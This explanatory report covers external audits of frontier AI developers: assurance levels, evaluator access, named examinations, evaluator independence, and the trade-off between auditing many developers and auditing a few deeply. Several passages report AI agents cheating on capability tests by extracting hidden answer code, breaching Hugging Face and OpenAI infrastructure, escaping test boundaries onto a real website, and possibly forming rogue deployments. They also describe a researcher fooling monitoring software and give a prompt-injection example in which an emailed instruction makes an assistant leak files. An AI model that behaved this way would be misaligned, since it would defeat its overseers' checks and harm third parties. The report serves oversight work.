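For some questions, documents and interviews matter as much as the model. Charnock and colleagues sort information about a model into four groups: its training data, its deployment settings, the developer's internal tests and the safeguards. For the company as a whole, Brundage and colleagues add minutes of meetings, incident reports, records of who approved a release, and interviews. An auditor needs records of past decisions and conversations with the people who made them to find out what staff actually do, because a written policy only describes what they are supposed to do.

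Two auditors with the same access can use very different methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of frontier developers, describes three ways to check a developer's own tests. In a replication, the assessor runs the tests again, which can reveal coding mistakes or results that depend on the exact wording of a question. An assessor who does only this can confirm a result from a test that measures the wrong thing. In a methodology review, the assessor judges whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. This review misses errors that appear only when someone runs the test, so the assessor can approve a good test that the developer ran badly. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the developer's argument from the test results to the decision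 to release.

The tools and budget that testers give a model also affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor who stopped at 10 million tokens could therefore have underestimated the model, even after months of work.

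Scores can be too high as well. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, then cut this to about six hours after discounting the tasks on which the model had cheated. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report which claim they were testing, the exact system and tools, the budget, and how they looked for cheating and other distortions. There is little reason to suspect this advice, even though outsiders evaluate OpenAI, because following it would often make the company's models look more dangerous.

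An auditor can check a claim directly or accept the company's written statement. Charnock and colleagues mention one such statement, in which OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such statements are useful because a company takes a risk by signing a false one, but readers should know which conclusions rest on them.

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as long enough for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had about a week. They think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. Such evaluators rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Duration is different from staff time. Six people working for one week and one person working for six weeks both spend 30 person-days, but the lone auditor has more time to wait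 for documents and follow up on answers.

An auditor's freedom is the easiest part to overlook. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry in response to what they find, while the company may correct factual errors in the draft. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had much less freedom. OpenAI limited them to questions agreed in advance and could redact any non-public information from their report, as Goyal and colleagues note. An auditor should also record refusals. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count this against the company, as financial auditors do.

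### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level grades how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The readiness dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, and all except level 1's depend on further investment.

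| Level | Duration | Typical access | Feasible from | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Already feasible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
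| 3: high | Several years | Full internals of all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, a small team examines one system. It runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. This can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards and obvious gaps in the company's documents. It can't reveal abilities that take skill to elicit, differences between documented and actual practice, or systems that the company does not mention. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so deliberate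 concealment would probably work.

Level 2 auditors use the developer's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, check records of past releases to see whether staff followed the rules, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can detect sloppiness, selective reporting of favourable results, and policies that staff ignore. But they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a secret training run.

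At level 3, everything the developer does is in scope. Several audit organisations follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and compare the developer's use of computing power with what it has declared, which would reveal a large undisclosed training run. They should catch most concealment. This still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. The developer is no longer allowed to pay the auditors, so they need other funding.

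Level 4 is for when people need to be able to trust the result even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat. One use Brundage and colleagues have in mind is checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Several independently chosen teams would check the same facts, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The company should be able to evade these checks only through a method the designers had never thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The paper describes level 4 as infeasible today and level 3 as very difficult at best.

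Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a company could count as "leading" if, for example, it had produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art at the time.

The paper describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that Illinois counts as a large frontier developer. If the estimate is roughly right, money is probably not the main obstacle to level 2 for these companies. The paper also mentions the lack of agreed methods and the need to protect trade secrets while outsiders examine them.

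### Limited and reasonable assurance

The levels extend a distinction that accountants use. An accountant who gives "limited" assurance typically reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong, while one who gives "reasonable" assurance has done more work and states an opinion that the accounts are fair. The sample conclusions in Brundage and colleagues follow this pattern. The level 1 auditor spent three weeks and "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, while the level 2 auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff had followed the release procedure.

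Level 1 is named after limited assurance, and the paper's glossary equates level 2 with reasonable assurance, which levels 3 and 4 go beyond. Level 1 may not qualify as an audit, because standards in some other fields require more work for something to be called one. Brundage and colleagues include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

The comparison with accounting can mislead in two ways. First, accountants check a company's books against long, detailed rules, but nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Two auditors could both give reasonable assurance that a developer manages its risks well and mean quite different things by "well", as can already happen in the EU's platform audits. Second, the public believes that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor's task was more modest, a problem accountants call the expectations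 gap. Someone who reads that an AI developer received "reasonable assurance" might not realise that the auditors had assumed its honesty.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can work carefully at any level and still mislead readers by treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it, all of which could happen at a hypothetical developer that sells an AI assistant to businesses.

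Suppose the auditor tests the assistant for a month and finds that it reliably refuses to write malicious software. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers use a more capable, unreleased model that was never trained to refuse such requests and has permission to change the company's servers. This is another case of portfolio blindness, because the auditor has examined only the company's best-behaved system.

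A second error arises because configurations change. The auditor tests the assistant in March, when it can only search the web. In April the developer allows it to run code and relaxes a filter after customers complain about refusals. The model is the same, so the developer can truthfully say that outsiders have audited it, but the product can now do things that no outsider has tested. The same error can occur without any change if the settings of the auditor's test copy never matched those of the real product.

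Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. One component of the assistant reads a customer's email and files, and another sends messages. The auditor tests each separately and finds no problem, since reading a file harms nobody and the second component sends only what it receives. Once the developer connects them, a stranger can email the customer a hidden instruction that makes the assistant forward confidential files. Testing only the components can also exaggerate the danger, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls.

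The last error is to check security at the wrong boundary. An auditor might try to break in through the assistant's public interface and find sound passwords, usage limits and good monitoring, while the developer keeps a backup of the model's weights in a storage system that a hundred contractors can open. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, and they suspect more cases.

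A level 1 audit can rule out only a few of these mistakes. Level 2 auditors check that the audited model matches the deployed one, which would catch some configuration changes. They might still miss the unreleased model or the backup if neither was in their sample. Auditors with less access can at least list what they did not examine. In the first case, the auditor could have warned most readers by stating that they saw no internal systems.

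### Other ways to classify examinations

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose instead of level. An assessor may confirm the developer's own work, test its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. These distinctions help in deciding what to count. For example, a specialist who designs a biology test for a developer is mainly helping it assess itself, even if the specialist works for somebody else.

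However, an assessment's purpose is a poor guide to its depth, because an assessor can spend an afternoon or six months confirming a claim. The Forum leaves timing and depth to developers, who should choose whatever gives the most meaningful results. It suggests, for example, that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That is sensible if the developer has judged the distance correctly, but an outsider may need to check that judgment. The Forum's report excludes broader auditing, so it was not meant to do the same job as the assurance levels.

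Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels for tests of dangerous capabilities:

| Access Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

They think developers could provide AL2 today. By this standard, the evaluators who had a week with a new model did not reach even the lowest level. The scheme is only partly independent of the assurance levels, because two of its five authors also helped write the paper that proposed them.

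The Access Levels are clearer than the assurance levels about what the developer must hand over, but they do not show what the evaluator did with it. Each level also combines three dimensions of access that don't always match. AL1, for example, is supposed to come with minimal information, but it includes details of the safety filters, which the same paper classes as substantial information. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies need not provide the same level of access on every dimension, so their three separate scales are more informative than the combined level.

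### Is deeper access always better?

Every scheme that ranks access assumes that an auditor who sees more will find more. In their third simulated audit, Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on replies from four openly available language models, giving the detectors access to none, some or all of each model's internal layers. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

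With 3,000 examples but no internal layers, the detectors scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 examples and the layer closest to the output, they scored 0.92, and with that layer and 3,000 examples, they scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor who could see every layer would have had deeper access than one who saw a single layer, but would have caught hardly any more of these lies. For one of the four models, however, the detectors kept improving with access to deeper layers.

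The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score was 0.99 on the kind used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, extra access made the detectors slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

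By contrast, a detector given only the model's final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 on the task of catching a developer who swaps one answer for another, no matter how much data it had.

These results help reconcile two claims in the literature. Charnock and colleagues say that one kind of access can't generally replace another, citing hidden backdoors that are very hard to find from the outside. Goyal and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes trade access for data or computing power. Both can be right, because how much a kind of access matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. The results come only from simulations, but they suggest that a grade for access means little unless the auditor states what question the access was meant to answer.

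Access also has no value if auditors don't use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents do little to help evaluators who have no time to read them. Auditors can waste hours in the same way, for example by testing a model with tools so poor that it loses track of every long task. An audit report should therefore state what the auditors used as well as what they were allowed to use.

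### What a rank can and cannot do

The assurance levels are ranks. Level 3 deserves more confidence than level 2, but the scale doesn't show how much more, so it makes no sense to average the numbers. Suppose one overseer completes three audits at levels 1, 1 and 3, and another completes three at level 2. The second overseer has the higher average, 2 against 1.7. If the four levels were labelled 1, 2, 10 and 20 instead, their order would be the same, but the first overseer would have the higher average, 4 against 2. It is better to publish how many audits reached each level.

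The boundaries between levels are vague too. Level 1 can last "a small number of months" and level 2 lasts at least "months", so a ten-week audit could be either. Auditors and developers would usually prefer to announce the higher level. An oversight body would need more precise definitions, and could give the same audit file to two graders to see whether they agree.

A more basic problem is that the levels combine scope with depth. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and examine it more closely. A team that spent a year studying every internal detail of one model would have no obvious level, because its access would resemble level 3 and its scope level 1. The levels work best for audits in which scope and depth increase together. Real audits are likely to go deeper in some areas than in others, because specialists don't know every area equally well and companies guard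 some secrets more closely.

### One audit, graded part by part

Suppose an auditor examines the invented developer for four months. The contract covers whether the assistant could help with cyberattacks and whether the safety team can stop a dangerous release. The auditor may publish a summary, but the developer can remove anything confidential from it. The table gives the nearest assurance level where the descriptions allow one.

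| Part of depth | Help with cyberattacks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Full internals of the assistant's model, nothing on the unreleased model (level 3 for one, none for the other) | Not applicable |
| Documents and staff | Internal test reports and eight engineers (level 2) | Written policy, organisation chart and one manager (level 1) |
| Methods | Repeated 12 of the developer's 40 tests and made its own attacks with good tools (level 2) | Read the policy (level 1) |
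| Evidence checked directly | Test results, and that customers use the same model (level 2) | None; accepted a signed statement (level 1) |
| Duration | Four months (level 2) | One week (below level 1) |
| Staff time | 2,900 hours (no level) | 100 hours (no level) |
| Freedom | Chose its own tests, but could not ask about other models (no clear level) | Could not ask for records of past releases (no clear level) |

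The auditor could defend calling this a level 2 audit, because it lasted four months and nearly all of the 3,000 hours went into work of that standard. But readers would probably assume the auditor had also checked the safety team's powers at level 2, when the conclusion about those powers rests on a policy, a manager and a signature.

A stricter overseer might grade the audit by its weakest part and call it level 1. The audit would then have the same grade as a three-week test of the assistant through its ordinary interface, and readers would not learn that the work on cyberattacks was much better. If overseers always graded this way, an auditor who could not improve the weakest part would get no credit for improving the others. Readers could not tell from either grade that the company's most capable model went unexamined.

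Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to describe the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the conclusions, and the reasoning alongside the level. This context is lost when somebody copies only the number into a table of developers. Such a table has room for a slightly longer entry, such as "Cyberattacks using the assistant, level 2; power to stop a release, level 1; unreleased model not examined."

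## How widely and how deeply are frontier developers examined today?

Outsiders tested models from at least six of nine prominent AI developers in 2025 and 2026, but only four of the nine are known to have given these testers access that the public does not have. None of the nine is known to have had a full-scope audit, meaning one that examines every area on a published list. Most examinations tested a single model over days or a few weeks.

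### Examinations in 2025 and 2026

METR lists its reports on its *Featured Research* web page and states whether each developer took part. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, records who tested each developer's latest models before release, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Five of the nine developers answered the institute's questions. For the other four (xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral), the institute had only public documents.

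The table combines these two records with reports on individual examinations. "Not disclosed" means the institute's index covers the topic but does not give the detail. A dash means the sources cited in this section do not give the detail, though a fuller document may.

| Examiner and developer | What was examined | Access | Duration | Staff | Developer's control over the text | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
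| METR; DeepSeek and Alibaba (February–June 2025) | Released DeepSeek and Qwen models | No help from the developers | — | — | None | Three reports |
| US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs; OpenAI (2025) | o3: hacking, biology, autonomy, scheming | Early and final versions, some without filters | Longest: over 2 weeks | — | Approval of pre-release results | Summaries; some separate reports |
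| METR; OpenAI (October 2025) | OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss | Test outputs and details of the method | Several weeks | — | Approval | Summary of the review |
| METR; Anthropic (October 2025, March and May 2026) | Anthropic's own risk reports | Non-public material, at least for the May review | — | — | — | Three reviews |
| METR; Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI (February–March 2026) | Risk of losing control of AI agents used inside the companies | Best internal models, non-public information | Two months at most | One person inside Anthropic; total — | — | Joint risk report |
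| UK institute; Anthropic (by June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7: hacking, alignment | Pre-release versions, full written reasoning | Not disclosed | — | Review, possible redaction | Anthropic's summary |
| US and UK institutes, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular; OpenAI (by June 2026) | GPT-5.5: biology, hacking, scheming | Early and final versions, some without trained refusals | Longest: 2–3 weeks | — | Approval of pre-release results | Summaries; some findings stay private |
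| Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis; Google (by June 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Relevant filters off | Longest: 2–3 weeks | — | Final say on the summary | Google's summary |
| Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and five others; Meta (by June 2026) | Muse Spark: biology, hacking, deception, resistance to misuse | Version without trained refusals | Not disclosed | — | Not disclosed | Meta's summary of at least Apollo's findings |
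| METR; OpenAI (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol: software and research abilities | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning | — | — | Approval | Report |
| UK institute; OpenAI and another developer (July 2026) | Attacks on simulated networks | Hacking filters off for OpenAI's model, live internet | 4 days | — | — | Account of incidents during the test |
| METR and a contractor; OpenAI (July–August 2026) | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | 6 days on site | 3 | Redaction of non-public information | Report |
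| SecureBio; OpenAI (by September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: biology | — | 4 business days | — | — | Disclosure of test conditions |
| METR; Anthropic (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | — | — | — | — | Report |
| METR; developers — (August–October 2026) | Second risk assessment exercise | — | — | — | — | — |

This table has a complete staff figure only for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so readers can't use it to calculate the hours each developer received. The last row is based on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which gives no details of the second exercise except its dates.

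### What the examiners could find out

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive on its main measurement despite unusually good access. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. It tried to estimate the length of tasks, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

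METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it treated cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it treated cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion depends to some extent on the developer's own results. METR also said that a test before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to internal systems.

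METR had more of that access in its pilot of February to March 2026, when it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR (2025) had announced that it would assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

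During the pilot, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find this very hard to do. An auditor with access only to the model could hardly have learned either fact. The pilot covered only loss of control over AI agents, and it relied partly on the companies' statements about how they had trained their models.

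A narrower examination can still lead to a firm verdict. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the section making this argument, using non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

The Hugging Face investigation examined a single event in depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work on their first two visits. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and added an overlapping set of 1,196. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have seen less than a quarter of the final set. The scope excluded the agents' later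 intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of the breach and its planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

Other incidents have received less outside attention. ITPro reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI and describes the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Of these, METR's list includes an investigation of only the breach, although its pilot also drew on incidents companies reported to it privately.

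The British and American government institutes test models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI was among the first to sign, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. For GPT-5.5, the American institute tested the model on biology and hacking, while the British one tested it on hacking and studied non-public details of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside evaluators, sometimes including the two institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private.

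Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests to fit, then received only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

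Tests can also come too late to protect the company itself. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 after it was in broad use inside the company. Meta's outside testers, however, finished testing Muse Spark before broad internal use.

Giving testers more freedom also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) describes two cases in which models reached real systems during outside tests. The UK institute had switched off hacking filters and allowed internet access to make its test realistic. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's boundaries, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but that was three days after the test began. At Irregular, a security company, a faulty set-up gave models internet access, and one broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. OpenAI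 says it will review how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. The review is justified, but stricter rules could make some tests shallower.

### Six, four or none out of nine

The nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* are a convenient group to study because an outside body chose them. In the next table, an examination counts as company-level if it covered how the developer runs its systems, not only the behaviour of one model.

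| Developer | Any external test | Test with non-public access | Company-level examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Released models only | None known | None known |
| Alibaba | Released models only | None known | None known |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Z.ai | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
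| Mistral | None known | None known | None known |
| **Confirmed** | **6 of 9 (67%)** | **4 of 9 (44%)** | **4 of 9 (44%)** |

The 44% for company-level examinations comes entirely from METR's pilot, which examined one kind of risk. Counting only companies that let examiners work on site would leave two, Anthropic and OpenAI, and counting only those that had a full-scope audit would leave none.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the first column because METR tested their models without their involvement. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, inspect its internal calculations and retrain it. An outsider can therefore have deeper access to a DeepSeek model than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, while knowing nothing about DeepSeek's unreleased models, its security or its staff. Such tests are useful to people who plan to run the model, but they do not examine the developer. If these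 tests were excluded, the first figure would also be four.

The evidence for two of the "unclear" entries is contradictory. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, said it had commissioned outside tests, the longest of which lasted over three weeks. But it also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share the model, and it would not name the testers. A year later it said it had commissioned no such tests of its latest model. xAI answered in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests. METR says xAI has given it access and computing credits, but METR's list contains no report on an xAI model. It seems fair to leave both companies out until someone names an examiner and describes an examination.

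Counting public safety benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM, would raise the first figure to nine or close to it. A stricter definition reduces the table's four to zero. The institute looked for independent reviews of each developer's own safety evaluations and recorded "not mentioned" for all nine, although METR had by then published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one of OpenAI's testing method. Those reviews were probably left out because the index rates each company on its latest model, and they concerned earlier ones.

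### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The table shows what is known of the resulting arrangements. Its OpenAI entries are based on descriptions by ITPro, Mother Jones and Apollo Research, except for the length of Transluce's work, which comes from Transluce's own announcement.

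| Assessor and host | May examine | People and time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Safeguards; whether models act in line with human values | — | — |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls during training, tests and internal use | Six people, four months | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
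| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest run of reinforcement learning | — | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | — | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says that assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI also announced protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. But according to ITPro's description, all four assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. They don't cover the security of model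 weights, who can stop a release, or whether models could help with biological weapons, though specialists such as SecureBio test for that biological risk separately.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presents the work as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less, and does not mention the September pledge. Comparing OpenAI's stated terms with Anthropic's supports his argument. METR's staff at Anthropic start with broad access, subject to a list of exclusions, while Transluce's staff at OpenAI start with only what OpenAI has approved. The difference could be smaller in practice, because OpenAI has said that assessors may ask for more access.

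However many person-days the new arrangements add, they leave the coverage figures unchanged, since both companies already counted in every column.

### How much can the examiners take on?

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, so its six people at Anthropic are more than 12% of its staff. Placing six at each of the nine developers would take 54 people, more than METR employs. Andrew Freedman estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He heads Fathom, a policy non-profit that campaigns for licensed verification bodies.

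Funding for AI evaluators is growing quickly. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million raised in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. Experienced staff are probably scarcer than funds. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will usually have had previous contact with the companies they assess.

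METR's work has also concentrated on two developers. METR lists 18 reports from 2025 and 2026, 15 of which involved a developer's cooperation. Fourteen of those 15 concerned only OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The exception is the pilot, which covered four companies, including Google and Meta. METR says it has also worked with Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but Amazon is not one of the four.

Computing adds to the cost of an audit. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach. That is roughly $22,000 for each of the 18 person-days on site, although the team also worked elsewhere. An examiner without free credits would need a large budget to analyse the same material.

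### Are the examiners independent?

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it does accept free computing. In one report, it disclosed that this computing and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies, and it shares a building with some of their employees. NPR reports these disclosures and adds that METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

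In its report on the breach, METR said it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that this worry influenced its judgement when drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The need for future access is a more serious concern than the free credits, because even an examiner with its own money needs the developer to let it in again.

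Other examiners do take payment. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the embedded work, and Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to promote businesses' use of AI tools. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed that conflict and that Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. Anthropic has said that it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. In CNBC's report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) responds to such worries and says that the company offers to pay all outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Google says the same about its own payments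 and adds that it checks testers for conflicts before hiring them.

Control over publication may matter more than payment. OpenAI's standard terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and they make findings from unreleased models confidential. The company says it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR confirms that it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But it also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and METR agrees that they should be able to check reports for them. A narrower right to remove only listed kinds of secret, with every deletion marked, would serve that purpose.

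Another criticism, made by Mother Jones, is that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team meets. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to working with independent assessors. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but if employees do believe that talking to assessors is dangerous, they will reveal less in interviews, whatever access the contract grants.

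The evidence does not suggest that developers simply buy favourable results. METR publicly rejected an argument in Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic has since let it work inside the company. METR also published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the top, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions other than the redactions it noted. But these examples come from one well-funded non-profit, and a report that a developer blocked would not appear on any list.

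Assessors at OpenAI have gained some freedom to describe the limits on their work. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 treat the agreement's terms as confidential. Under a November 2026 agreement, Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI can still refuse Apollo a document, but Apollo should be able to tell readers that the refusal limited what it could examine.

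## Should limited staff examine more developers, or fewer in greater depth?

METR doesn't employ enough people to place six evaluators at each of nine developers. An overseer with a similar shortage has to choose between short audits of many developers and long audits of a few. At frontier developers, longer audits will probably find more serious faults, because auditors need so much time to get access and learn how each company works. But if the overseer leaves out the same developers every year, it will know little about them, and they will have little reason to fear an audit.

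### The case for breadth

An audit programme can prevent faults as well as find them. In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to a 1968 paper on crime by Gary Becker, a company weighs what it would gain by breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If only auditors can detect the breach, that chance has two parts:

chance of detection = chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the fault

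Examining every developer means that none can count on avoiding an audit. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping some safety tests. If the chance of detection is 25%, a penalty of more than $40 million, in fines or lost business, makes skipping them unprofitable on average. If the developer knows that no auditor will come, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

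Auditors who visit many developers can also compare them. Suppose nine companies record everything their internal AI agents do and a tenth records half. An auditor who has seen only the tenth may believe its engineers when they say full records are impractical. Comparison matters more for AI than for accounting because AI auditing does not yet have agreed, detailed standards for judging a single company.

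Finally, a single careless developer could cause a disaster, and it may be one that nobody has examined. An overseer that picks four of ten companies for long audits can only guess about the other six. Short visits to all ten could reveal obvious problems, such as a company with nobody in charge of security, and help the overseer decide where to send staff next.

### The case for depth

Short audits can miss the most serious faults. The METR researcher who disabled Anthropic's monitoring software spent weeks inside the company. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach did not receive most of the transcripts until their third visit.

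A company with something to hide benefits most from a short audit. The company can take a week to produce each document and choose a few well-prepared employees for interviews. Auditors who stay for months can compare what different employees tell them and ask again about a missing record.

Auditors need time to understand even an honest company. Each developer has its own tools for training models, monitoring them and approving releases, and auditors must learn how these work before they can tell a fault from a harmless oddity. They have to do this again at every company, so in a programme of ten short audits they could spend most of their time learning the tools.

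A short audit can also do harm if it finds nothing. The developer can advertise the clean report, and customers or legislators may then worry less about a company that the auditors barely looked at.

### 4,000 hours and ten developers

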